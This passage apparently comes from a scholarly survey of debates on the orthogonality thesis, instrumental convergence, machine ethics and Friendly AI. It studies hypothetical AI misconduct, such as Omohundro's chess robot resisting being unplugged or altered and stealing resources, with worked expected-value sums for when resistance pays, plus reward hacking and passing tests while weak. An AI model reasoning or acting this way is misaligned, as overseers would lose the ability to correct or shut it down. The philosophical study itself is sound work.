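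The paperclip maximiser would probably not make this mistake, because it has to predict what people will do, and the easiest way to do that is to treat them as planners with purposes. A machine far more intelligent than us might still think of our plans as we think of a goldfish's.

Kornai's other concession is more serious. A proof shows only that whoever rejects its conclusion contradicts themselves, and he admitted that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild". People live with it all the time, and his example is eating a slice of cheesecake we know we should not eat. The comparison with squaring the circle therefore fails, because no one can ever square the circle, but an agent could do what Gewirth's theorem forbids as easily as before. The theorem would prove only that the agent was inconsistent, and a paperclip maximiser has no reason to mind that if it still makes as many paperclips.

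Kornai tried to close this gap with a further theorem, modelled on one by the logician Per Lindström. It would show that any system of reasoning more powerful than the one used to prove Gewirth's principle would also prove the principle. Machines that respected the principle would then have an advantage over those that did not, and could keep them in order. He called this speculative, and it seems to confuse proving the principle with obeying it. A machine could use the more powerful logic, derive the principle, and ignore it. Without the further theorem, Kornai said, his programme would amount to a study of how to design AIs that submit to ethical reasoning voluntarily. That is a worthwhile aim, but defenders of orthogonality share it.

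### Two senses of "intelligence"

Some philosophers judge people's goals as well as their planning, and by their standards Danaher's imaginary person who wants to count every blade of grass is irrational. If "intelligence" has this thicker meaning, the orthogonality thesis is false almost by definition, but a brilliant planner with a foolish goal is no less dangerous. The thicker meaning matters only if there is some reason why a brilliant planner would also be intelligent in that sense.

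In the philosophy journal *Ratio*, Müller and Cannon accept both orthogonality and the claim that superintelligent AI might escape human control. But they argue that the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses, so an argument that combines them equivocates.

Müller and Cannon say that people who argue a superintelligence would escape our control imagine an intelligence like ours but much greater. Humans can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might decide that it was pointless, and a machine that far surpassed us in every intellectual task should be able to do the same. The orthogonality thesis, however, concerns only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal.

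Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough by itself. AlphaZero plays Go far better than any human but threatens nobody, because it knows nothing outside the game. To become a threat, it would have to look beyond the game and notice, for example, that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who may decide that losing this battle will help to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can widen its view like the general would not go on to ask whether its goal is worth having.

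Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++. In the usual story, the program can think that it will not win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should not stab people because stabbing hurts them. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary.

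Müller and Cannon consider two ways to save the argument. Its defenders could say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. Müller and Cannon reply that human extinction is then a "risk" only from some points of view, and that the defenders should say so openly. Or the defenders could say that the machine would see the moral truth without being moved by it. Müller and Cannon accept that this is possible, but say that it needs an argument and that anyone who adopts this view no longer needs the orthogonality thesis.

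Dung replies in the journal *Analysis* that the orthogonality thesis was always about the independence of intelligence and final goals, and does not deny that intelligence brings skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might reason about ethics better than any human and have no interest in acting on its conclusions. It might also be able to reconsider its goals but never want to change them. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would make fewer paperclips if it adopted a nobler aim.

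On this reading, AlphaGo+++ can have every thought on Müller and Cannon's second list. It can know that stabbing hurts, and it will use that fact to predict how people will react. The dispute is partly about what the orthogonality thesis claims, and Bostrom's wording favours Dung because it concerns which goals an intelligent agent could have, not which thoughts it could think.

Müller and Cannon can still point out that people do change their goals after reflection, and Dung has to explain why machines would be different. He suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons away. This is not very convincing, because hunger strikers act against the drive to eat for the sake of a principle, and what matters here is how an agent acts. He also suggests that people and machines get their goals in different ways, so intelligence and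 final goals might be independent in machines even if they are not in us.

Dung's evidence for orthogonality comes from reinforcement learning, in which programmers write a reward function and the system learns whatever behaviour scores highest. Dung argues that people can train such a system to excel at almost any reward function, as long as the rewards are not too rare, and that sophisticated systems will pursue very silly ones. Programs trained on video games, for example, have learned to circle endlessly because doing so earned points. If the reward function determines a system's goals, then skill and goals are independent in systems that people already build. But Dung is unsure how far this extends to systems trained in other ways, whose final goals are harder to identify.

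The philosopher Peter Railton (2020) suggested that a mind may learn to respond to evidence and to moral considerations together, so that engineers could not easily remove the second ability without damaging the first. He cites research on psychopaths, whose cognitive deficits may be a sign of this connection. Even if orthogonality is true, most superintelligent machines could then turn out to be moral. Dung's reply does not answer this suggestion as easily, because it works only if intelligence brings moral understanding without moral concern.

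For this reason Dung says that a critic would have to show that a mind must have certain final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He leaves open whether a machine could learn the full range of real-world skills under every reward function. If it could not, a superintelligence's possible goals would be limited, though a machine might stay within those limits by being curious or patient and still have no concern for people.

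## Instrumental convergence: what academic readers accepted and questioned

Kornai did not dispute the second half of Bostrom's paper, on instrumental convergence. He described freedom and well-being, which Gewirth thinks every agent needs, as a subset of the goals Bostrom expected intelligent machines to share.

Bostrom holds that some things would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. If he is right, we can predict some of what a superintelligence will seek even if we know almost nothing about its final goals. The prediction should be more reliable for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them. It doesn't cover how a superintelligence would get these things, since it might find ways nobody has thought of.

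### Five goals and their exceptions

Bostrom's first category is self-preservation. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it continues to exist. A machine need not value survival as an end in itself, and a program that can make exact copies of itself may not value the survival of any one copy.

For such a program, keeping its final goals matters more than keeping a particular body. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and allows several exceptions. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others check that it has, because otherwise nobody would make deals with it. It might want to become compassionate, or delete a part of its goal that takes up memory but will almost never matter. People also change their goals, as when someone who does not much like children decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own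 sake.

Cognitive enhancement usually helps an agent, but it takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He thinks intelligence would be most valuable to an agent with a nearly unlimited goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

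Bostrom uses "technological perfection" to mean finding more efficient ways to turn whatever an agent has into whatever it wants. Whether a technology is an improvement depends on the agent's goals. Mechanised looms made weaving more efficient, but handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods had good reason to oppose them.

The last category is resource acquisition. With advanced technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal, and a single self-copying space probe could begin to colonise much of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to defend it. An agent might not find expansion worthwhile if it lacked such technology or if rivals had already taken everything within reach. Bostrom admitted that nobody yet understood how rivals would complicate the thesis.

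Bostrom credited the idea to Omohundro but avoided the word "drive", because it suggests a psychological urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file them.

### The chess robot

Omohundro restated his case in a chapter for the Springer volume edited by Eden and colleagues and in a 2014 paper in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, which he had posted as a preprint, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, in 2013. Both works use the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), an extract from the paper, he reasons that the robot will resist being unplugged, because it would then win no more games. It will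 also resist anyone who tries to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It has reason to rob banks, because it could spend the money on chess books and tutors, and to break into computers, because it could use the extra computing power for its calculations. Omohundro compares it to a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

He assumed that the robot maximises expected utility, meaning that for each action it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the action with the highest total. He knew that no real machine could do this perfectly, but he argued that irrational agents lose resources to others who exploit their mistakes, and that a machine able to redesign itself would correct such mistakes in advance.

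An invented example shows how much the argument depends on what the robot would lose by resisting. Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 more games if it stays on, and to win 60 per cent of them, or 600 games. An engineer comes to unplug it permanently. If the robot does nothing, it wins no more games. If it resists and has a 10 per cent chance of stopping the engineer, it can expect 0.1 × 600 = 60 wins. Even a tiny chance of success would make resistance worthwhile, because the robot would lose nothing by trying.

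Now suppose the engineer only wants to repair the robot and will turn it back on with 90 per cent probability, but will scrap it if it resists and fails. Cooperation is worth an expected 540 wins, so resistance is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent.

The same is true of theft. Suppose stolen computing power would raise the robot's expected total to 700 wins, but it will win nothing if someone catches it. If the chance of being caught is *q*, the robot can expect 700(1 − *q*) wins from stealing, which is more than 600 only if *q* is below one in seven. A clumsy robot would therefore not steal, but a very capable one might.

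Designers could make the robot care about its victims. If it counted a killing as a loss of 1,000 wins, it would not kill to protect 600 wins, but it might kill to protect a million. Omohundro also doubted that designers could foresee everything they needed to forbid. If they made the robot hate coming within ten feet of a cash machine, it could rob people from ten feet away, and if they forbade it to use force, it could hire someone else to use it. He proposed starting with deliberately limited machines that engineers could mathematically prove safe, and using them to help design more powerful ones.

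A modest goal doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips and keeps acquiring resources to check that it has counted correctly. Suppose the robot wants to win just one game and is 99.9 per cent sure that it has. If it has a 60 per cent chance of winning another, playing again would raise its confidence to 99.96 per cent, which is reason enough to continue if it has nothing to lose. If it would lose even a thousandth of the value of its goal by playing again, it would stop, because the expected gain is only 0.0006 of that value. So a limited goal makes the robot safe only if it has something to lose by continuing.

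### Replies to Omohundro and Arel

Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, who had co-written a book on machine morality, replied to Omohundro's chapter in the Springer volume. They accepted that machines need careful design for people to live with them, but thought he had misunderstood the danger. They accused him of the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, Yudkowsky's name for assuming that a machine will do something because it can.

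This isn't quite fair, because Omohundro does give the robot a motive. Each crime is supposed to help it win more games. But Allen and Wallach also say it is far from clear that such behaviour would maximise the machine's expected utility. They have a point, because Omohundro lists what the robot would gain from a robbery without estimating what it would risk.

They also objected to modelling intelligent agents as the selfish utility-maximisers of economic theory. Even bacteria cooperate, and biologists have several explanations of why cooperation evolves. Simple rules of thumb can serve an animal well in its usual environment. If "as rational as possible" covers such rules, they wrote, Omohundro's thesis has "no teeth, predicting nothing but allowing everything". They thought his claim that natural selection makes species ever more rational was untestable, and asked how anyone would know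 whether today's squirrels are more rational than their ancestors.

These are good objections to the evolutionary part of the chapter, but they are weaker against a machine built to pursue a goal, which could plan well even if animals such as squirrels do not. The evolution of cooperation is not very reassuring, because organisms often cooperate when they are related or need one another, and a superintelligence might not need us. Omohundro expected machines to seek peace with agents they could not defeat, but this would protect us only while we were strong enough to resist.

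In the same volume, the computer scientist Itamar Arel made the bolder claim that conflict between people and machines that learn from rewards was inescapable. Such a machine estimates the reward it will get and adjusts the estimate after each experience. If it expects 10 points but gets 12 every time, and each time moves its estimate halfway to 12, the estimate rises to 11, then 11.5, then 11.75. The gap between the actual and expected reward shrinks towards zero. Arel inferred that the machine would always want more, and would eventually see people as obstacles.

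In his reply, "Can't we just talk?", William Rapaport accepted the mathematics for the sake of argument, but pointed out that people also try to maximise their well-being and have developed ways of limiting the harm this causes. He suggested that we could give machines some of those methods. He also argued that a machine with general intelligence would have to understand language and reason explicitly, so we could hope to negotiate with it.

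Rapaport's reply shows that wanting more does not make conflict inevitable, since people who want more often trade, but it does not show that negotiation would work with a machine that could take what it wanted. The chess robot could negotiate very well and still break every promise once it no longer needed our help. Arel's mathematics deserved more suspicion. In standard methods of this kind, the machine tries to maximise the reward, and the surprise only corrects its estimate. A machine that already gets the highest possible reward has no surprises and no reason to change what it does.

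*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from the Utrecht University project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects to Omohundro that a chess program that considers only legal moves will never think of interfering with an engineer. It adds that designers who let the program consider actions outside the game should not be surprised when it finds harmful ones, just as nobody should be surprised if an armed military drone that has learned chess shoots its opponent. The objection limits Omohundro's thesis but gives little reassurance about general AI, which is useful because it can consider many kinds of action.

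### Why convergence met less resistance

Convergence seems to have drawn fewer philosophical objections than orthogonality in academic publications between 2008 and 2015. Orthogonality prompted Kornai's research programme, and Armstrong wrote a paper to defend it. The nearest equivalent for convergence was Allen and Wallach's short commentary, which is mostly about Omohundro's theory of rationality. Lecture audiences could be much more hostile. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled people standing up, red in the face, and screaming.

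One likely reason is that convergence assumes only that agents take the means to their ends, which followers of Hume and Kant can both accept. Orthogonality raises the question of whether reason can tell us what to want, and they have long disagreed about that. Political philosophers also knew a similar idea from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which used the term "primary goods" for things that a rational person wants whatever else they want, such as liberty, opportunity and income.

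The wording of the thesis also made it hard to refute. Bostrom says that "many" agents are "likely" to pursue these goals, so a single exception, such as a monk who gives away everything he owns, is not a counterexample. To refute the thesis, a critic would need a way to measure how likely such exceptions are, and the early discussion had none. The lack of objections is therefore only weak evidence that philosophers were convinced.

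### Later tests

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* later used decision theory to provide a way of measuring instrumental convergence. Gallow first separates two claims in Bostrom's definition, that certain things would be useful to have and that agents will probably pursue them. Being a billionaire would help many people achieve their goals, but most do not try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad draws the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

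A defender of Bostrom could say that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so this defense already assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. That is true, but the chance of failure also matters, and a more capable agent will fail less often whatever it wants.

Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and chooses its desires at random from all possible ones. On a menu of three options, an option counts as convergent in a weak sense if Sia has a better than one in three chance of choosing it. Gallow found three biases:

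- Sia tends to avoid leaving things to chance. A coin toss between two outcomes is often middling, because a good outcome and a bad one partly cancel out. If the strengths of Sia's desires follow a bell curve, and the menu has two certain outcomes and one coin toss, Sia chooses the toss about 30 per cent of the time instead of 33.
- Sia tends to keep its present desires, as Bostrom predicted.
- Sia tends to prefer options that leave it more choices later. If one option leads to a single outcome and another lets Sia choose later between two, the best of the three outcomes is equally likely to be any of them, so Sia keeps its options open two times in three.

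Gallow found no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources, and concluded that these results give at best weak support to Bostrom's later claim that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence.

The preference for more choices can still favour survival in particular cases. If Sia could choose among nine futures by staying on, and being switched off would lead to only one, it would want to stay on nine times in ten. The other results depend heavily on the assumption of random desires, since a random desire is as likely to favour Sia being switched off as Sia running. But engineers build machines to do things, and a machine usually has to be running to do them. Gallow's argument is therefore strongest against inferring danger from the nature of goals in general. It applies less to the goals engineers are likely to choose, though some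 of those are harmless too. In one of Gallow's examples, a machine that wants to fetch your milk as soon as possible would only delay itself by hoarding resources.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two main kinds of account supports dangerous convergence. On probabilistic accounts, an action promotes a goal by making it more likely, so whether it does depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a chess robot has a 40 per cent chance of winning a tournament if it does nothing, 50 per cent if it steals a computer and 60 per cent if it practises. Stealing promotes winning compared with doing nothing, but not compared with practising. On accounts based on fit, an action promotes a goal by making the world match it better. A stolen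 computer is not a won game, so it is not obvious that stealing one promotes winning at all.

A defender could avoid the word "promote" and ask only which action has the highest expected utility, as Omohundro did. That would answer the conceptual question, but the defender would then have to estimate the downsides and probabilities involved in real cases.

Even goal preservation, which Gallow's results support, is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. Someone who gives up a goal no longer has it, so they are not failing to take the means to a goal they have. This argument is most persuasive when an agent simply drops a goal. But if the chess robot learns on Monday that engineers will change its goal on Tuesday, then on Monday it still wants to win at chess, and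 stopping them would help it do so.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a different doubt, that AIs might want power but not enough to destroy humanity for it. States seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. The chess robot that counted a killing as a loss of 1,000 wins also gave human life some weight, but whether that was enough to stop it from killing depended on how many wins were at stake.

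## Friendly AI, fragile values and the machine ethicists

If an intelligent machine will seek resources and protect itself in pursuit of almost any goal, it matters a great deal which goal it has. By 2008 the academic field of machine ethics was already studying how to make machines behave well, and advocates of Friendly AI had to explain why that work would not be enough.

### Robots with small dilemmas

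Machine ethicists ask how machines should behave towards people, whereas computer ethics, an older subject, deals mostly with what people do with computers. An article in *Scientific American* (2010) gives a typical case. Two residents of an assisted-living home want the television remote control, one to watch *The View* and the other *The Price Is Right*. A robot assistant has to decide who gets it, and the other resident will be upset.

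Other cases had higher stakes. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit 2006) begins with a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a track where it will kill one. On their blog, Wallach and Allen (2008) pointed to a Pentagon request for software that would let a team of robots search a building for people. Machines like these are far less intelligent than we are, but they may have to act when nobody is there to decide for them.

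One of the two main approaches to putting ethics into such machines was top-down. Engineers choose a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and write a program that applies it. Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* lists as an open question whether such theories give a procedure that a computer could follow. A utilitarian robot in charge of the television remote would have to predict how much each resident would enjoy each programme, and how long anyone who didn't get their choice would stay upset. The article describes the field as mostly philosophical reflection, with a few experiments.

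In the bottom-up approach, the machine acquires moral behaviour through learning, simulated evolution or gradual adjustment by engineers. Wallach (2007) noted that any complex agent is difficult to evolve inside a computer. Engineers may also be unable to say exactly what a machine has learned.

One experiment combined the two. According to *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* in Philosophy Now, the researchers took three duties from a textbook of medical ethics: to respect patients' choices, to avoid harming them and to promote their welfare. They then gave a learning program cases on which ethicists had clear intuitions, and the program worked out a principle for deciding between the duties when they conflict.

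Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (Oxford University Press, 2009) called existing software "ethically blind" because it makes decisions without moral reasoning. Their standard for improvement was modest. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, they wanted "functional morality", which a machine has, conscious or not, if it adjusts its behaviour in light of the harms it may cause or the duties it may neglect.

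### A harder demand

Friendly AI has to meet a much stricter standard. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues define it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as AI with benevolent motives that stay reliably stable while it improves itself. Suppose a machine redesigns itself fifty times, with a 99 per cent chance each time that its goals survive intact. If nobody repairs any damage, the chance that they survive all fifty redesigns is 0.99⁵⁰, about 60 per cent. The robot with the remote control does not redesign itself, and if it behaves badly the staff can switch it off and call the manufacturer.

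Machine ethicists heard this contrast at a conference on computing and philosophy in Tokyo. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) pointed out that the field usually assumes that machines will have less autonomy than people, that people will improve them step by step, and that they will operate within a human society. They agreed that these assumptions fit the near future well, but argued that they make the problem much easier and may not hold for machines at least as capable as people.

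The same three presented a second paper in Tokyo, *Which consequentialism?* (2009), on theories that judge actions by their results. Some machine ethicists had suggested building such a theory into machines, while admitting that there are many versions. The paper describes questions that every version has to settle and on which people's intuitions conflict. A standard example is whether to add up welfare or average it. A world of 100 people with a welfare of 1 each is better than a world of 10 people with a welfare of 8 each by total welfare (100 against 80), but worse by average welfare.

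They also compared a machine that follows a moral theory with a person who professes the same theory. A person who decides that the crowded world is better will probably do nothing about it, because affection, habit and doubt also influence what people do. A machine built only to apply the theory would have none of these restraints. They concluded that machine ethics could not fully succeed without drawing on moral psychology.

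### What machine ethicists made of Friendly AI

The last chapter of Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* has a section on the Singularity and on how to ensure that machines at least as intelligent as people are friendly to them. Some readers thought this was far too little. In a 2009 review, also titled *Moral Machines*, the blogger Bayesian Investor, who had praised Yudkowsky's chapter the year before, called the book complacent about the risks of superhuman AI. Allen and Wallach answered the complaint in the MIT Press volume *Robot Ethics*, where they listed it among the objections to their book, according to the forum post *Allen and Wallach on Friendly AI*.

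Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, was more openly sceptical about the Singularity. He wrote that optimistic believers in it expect the resulting machines to be essentially friendly to human beings. That fits some futurists but not Yudkowsky, who thought that what he called "Friendly AI" would not happen unless people worked out how to build it. Allen also wrote that friendly AI "will require considerable scientific progress on a number of fronts", which is close to Yudkowsky's own view.

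The bluntest rejection of Friendly AI was "Robot Ethics: Why 'Friendly AI' Won't Work" by Thomas Blake, Bernd Carsten Stahl and N. B. Fairweather, published in the proceedings of ETHICOMP 2008, a computer ethics conference. Stahl had earlier written about whether a computer could obey Kant's categorical imperative. The 2008 paper seems to have had little effect on the debate. It is the earliest work in the *AI risk bibliography (draft)* whose title attacks Friendly AI, but the bibliography omits most of the machine ethics literature because so little of it discusses existential risk.

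### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) made the fullest case that the machine ethicists' methods would fail for a superintelligence in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, their chapter in the Springer volume. They used the term "machine superoptimizer" instead of "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with virtues such as honesty.

Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppable genie that tells you it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe forever. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly what people tell it and, in one story, polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie is dangerous because it takes its instructions literally and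 is powerful enough to use methods nobody would expect.

Suppose you tell the genie to maximise pleasure. If you define pleasure by what happens in human brains, the genie could alter everyone's brain so that lying motionless on the ground feels as good as anything can. If you define it more broadly, as any reward signal in any mind, the genie could replace us with trillions of tiny digital minds, each with its reward signal at the maximum.

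Suppose an ordinary human life takes 100 units of energy and contains 10 units of pleasure, while a tiny mind takes one unit of energy and has one unit of pleasure. With 1,000 units of energy, the genie can support either ten people, for 100 units of pleasure, or 1,000 tiny minds, for 1,000 units, so it chooses the tiny minds rather than the people.

Telling the genie that friendship and knowledge matter too may not help. If these add 50 units to the 10 units of pleasure in each human life, ten people are worth 600, still less than the alternative's 1,000. The genie prefers people only if everything in a life besides pleasure is worth more than 90 units, or nine times the pleasure. You could instead tell it that repeated copies of one experience count for less and less, but a literal genie might then make each copy slightly different.

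Muehlhauser and Helm argue that the other theories fail as well. A genie that minimises suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One that satisfies people's desires would find that those desires conflict, and that it is easier to rewire people to want something simple. They say rules fail too, because a machine would treat a rule outside its goals as an obstacle to get around, while a rule inside them, such as "do not harm humans", depends on vague words. They cite Wallach and Allen on the conflicts that even a single rule can create. They also reject learning from examples, because the machine may learn the wrong lesson, as in the story of the camouflaged tanks, and because a superintelligence would create situations unlike any in its training.

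In an essay for IEET, Danaher called the genie a clever thought experiment and read it as a version of the argument for AI doom. It supports the fragility of value less directly. Most of the theories that Muehlhauser and Helm test in detail contain only one value, so the tests show that maximising a single good thing could be terrible, but not that maximising a nearly complete list of values would be. Muehlhauser and Helm admit that they cannot show that every moral theory would fail. They leave readers to test about a dozen others, including the Andersons' version of W. D. Ross's duties, the kind of theory used in the medical experiment.

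The test also relies on our dislike of the results. Muehlhauser and Helm note that some philosophers still defend hedonistic utilitarianism, and a determined hedonist could say that a universe of blissful tiny minds is wonderful and that our dislike of it is mere prejudice. Such a person would not object to the genie, but most people would, and they would have to live with the outcome or be killed by it.

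### What we would want if we knew more

Muehlhauser and Helm thought psychology showed more strongly than the genie thought experiment that human values are hard to specify. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which face was more attractive. They then secretly swapped some of the photographs and asked the men to explain their choices. Few noticed, and some gave reasons that could not have been true, such as saying they had chosen a woman for her smile when the woman they had actually chosen was not smiling. Other studies found that the smell of fresh bread affects people's moral judgements.

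These findings make it doubtful that people could write down their values accurately. They also suggest that some influences on our judgements, such as being near a bakery, are not worth copying into a superintelligence.

Muehlhauser and Helm therefore recommended a machine that pursues what people would want under better conditions. People already have desires about their desires, as when Mary wants cake but wishes she did not. Philosophers had developed theories that what is good for people is what they would want if fully informed. In 2004, Yudkowsky had proposed a version for machines called "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presented it to machine ethicists as an alternative to programming in any particular moral theory.

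Such a machine would not be bound to the moral opinions of its makers' time, and it might find that people's values conflict less once they know the facts. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of Johnny, who wants to worship Jesus, and Abir, who wants to worship Allah, and suggest that their wishes may converge when both learn that neither Jesus nor Allah exists. Many people would reject that claim, so whoever designs the procedure has to take sides on some of the questions it was supposed to leave open. Muehlhauser and Helm leave other questions for later research, including whose values to extrapolate, by what method, and how far those values would converge.

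In his commentary on the chapter, published in the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, the philosopher Jordi Vallverdú said he accepted the idea of machine superoptimizers but none of the chapter's ideas about ethics. He thought that every community has its own moral code and that these codes rest on basic ideas beyond the reach of reason, so nobody could discover "true values". At best, people could collect the rules that many communities happen to share.

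Part of this does not apply to Muehlhauser and Helm, who explicitly decline to say whether morality has any foundation. They want to find out what people would value, which need not be what is truly valuable. But if Vallverdú is right about the codes, people's values may differ just as much after they learn more, and the machine would have no single set to pursue.

Vallverdú also argued that a creature's body determines how it experiences the world and what it can want, so a machine with a different body and mind would have its own ethics. Muehlhauser and Helm had said that a superoptimizer need not have feelings. Even if it must have them, a machine with its own alien ethics is exactly what Muehlhauser and Helm were worried about.

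### Yudkowsky's chapter and Allen's reply

Yudkowsky's "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", in the same volume, is largely a shortened version of his 2008 chapter, with the same examples of the bug-eyed monster, the communists and the tanks. It addresses the claim that Friendly AI won't work. No general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it does multiplication, but engineers still make chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. An engineer can likewise find a bridge design that will carry thirty tons without assessing every possible structure. On this view, building a Friendly AI requires one design that people can show to be safe. Anyone who calls the task impossible is making a claim about every design anyone will ever think of.

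The argument makes a flat claim of impossibility hard to defend, but Yudkowsky himself says it does not show that people will find the design in time. He does not mention Blake, Stahl and Fairweather.

In his commentary, Allen finds little fault with Yudkowsky's warnings about choosing the wrong goal or coding the right one badly. But he compares them to the stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high, which is true and unhelpful. He had first heard the story about the tanks more than 25 years earlier. He complains that Yudkowsky cites nothing published after 2004. Others had since proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines, Allen notes, but Yudkowsky never says whether any of them is on the right track. Allen particularly dislikes that Yudkowsky asks readers to "flash forward" to a superintelligent AI without giving any clue about how it came to exist.

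Allen thought the risks depend on the route to superintelligence. A superintelligence that grew out of self-driving cars might be dangerous in different ways from one that grew out of military robots. An AI that reasons from explicit principles might fail differently from one that learned everything from experience. These are good points, and the 2012 chapter does not answer them.

Allen and Yudkowsky disagreed most about testing. In Allen's account, engineers improve existing designs through repeated trials, so they can learn from failures. Yudkowsky feared a machine that passes every trial while it is weak and fails only once it is too powerful to correct. Allen did not address that fear. In his summary, Yudkowsky's message was that we should be neither terrified of superhuman AI nor naive about making it nice, although Yudkowsky had written that mistaken confidence in an AI's friendliness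 is an obvious path to global catastrophe.

The two groups argued with each other only briefly, and often without addressing each other's points. The Singularity Institute's side made more effort to engage. Its members went to a machine ethicists' conference, cited their work and tested their methods, though Yudkowsky did not. The machine ethicists mostly replied in short commentaries and in answers to objections. Each side also judged the other's work by a problem that work was not meant to solve, such as governing the universe in the case of the medical program, or handling everyday devices like a television remote control in the case of coherent extrapolated volition.

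### Brundage on the limits of machine ethics

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Miles Brundage (2014) argued that even successful ethical programming can never guarantee good behaviour, though it may make it more likely in some situations. He attributed this to the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of machines and the complexity of the world.

The first of these is the hardest to overcome. If moral principles conflict, and careful people disagree about which should give way, no program can satisfy everyone, however well it is written. The robot in the assisted-living home could let the residents take turns with the remote control or give it to whoever would enjoy it most, and reasonable people would object to either policy.

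A superintelligence would have far more computing power and a better understanding of the world, so two of the three limits would matter less. But cleverness would not settle a disagreement about what is right, unless Kantians are correct that reason can do so. Advocates of extrapolation hope that people would disagree less if they knew more, which would partly solve the problem, but nobody has shown that they would. Errors could also do much more harm. An occasional unfair decision by a robot matters little, but one serious mistake by a machine that nobody could correct might be permanent. Kornai, writing in the same journal in the same year, wanted the kind of guarantee that Brundage thought machine ethics could not provide.

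Brundage also argued that machine ethics would not ensure good outcomes for society even if researchers solved all its technical problems, because people would still have to choose to use the solution. A company could sell a robot that favours residents who pay extra, and an army could remove a search robot's ethical constraints. The same applies to Friendly AI, because a perfect design would not protect anyone if a less careful laboratory built a superintelligence first.

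## Singularity Hypotheses (2012): paired commentaries and the charge of faith

Allen's complaints about Yudkowsky and Vallverdú's about Muehlhauser and Helm both appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, whose editors had asked for them. Of the book's 20 chapters, 17 end with at least one short commentary by someone else. The table of contents on co-editor Eric Steinhart's website, titled *The Singularity Hypothesis*, lists 21 commentaries.

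Three of the four editors, Steinhart, James Moor and Johnny Søraker, are philosophers. The fourth, Amnon Eden, is a computer scientist. Eden and colleagues invited the contributors and describe both the essays and the commentaries as peer-reviewed. Springer published the book in a series on open problems in modern science. It has a 2012 copyright date but came out in April 2013.

### Two things called a singularity

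Eden and colleagues begin by distinguishing two scenarios that are both called the singularity. In one, software improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. In the other, people enhance their own minds and bodies, or copy their brains into computers, until their successors are no longer human in any familiar sense. The first part of the book argues that the machine scenario is likely, and the second is about what such machines would value. The third covers enhanced humans, and the last is called "Skepticism".

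The editors thought that every account of a singularity combines acceleration with discontinuity, and they used these two features to decide which manuscripts were on the subject. They also set out an "argument from acceleration", which they trace mainly to Kurzweil. According to this argument, technology has long progressed at an increasing rate, will probably do so for several more decades, and will transform human life if it does. Kurzweil expected this transformation around 2045. The idea is older than computers. In 1904 the American writer Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration based on how much coal people burned, and he later calculated that the climax would come in about 2025.

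The argument for AI risk does not depend on any of these curves. Good's reasoning starts with a machine that can design better machines, and it holds equally well whether progress before then was speeding up or slowing down. A critic can therefore refute Kurzweil without addressing Good, and several of the book's sceptics do roughly that.

### Muehlhauser and Salamon, and Hanson's reply

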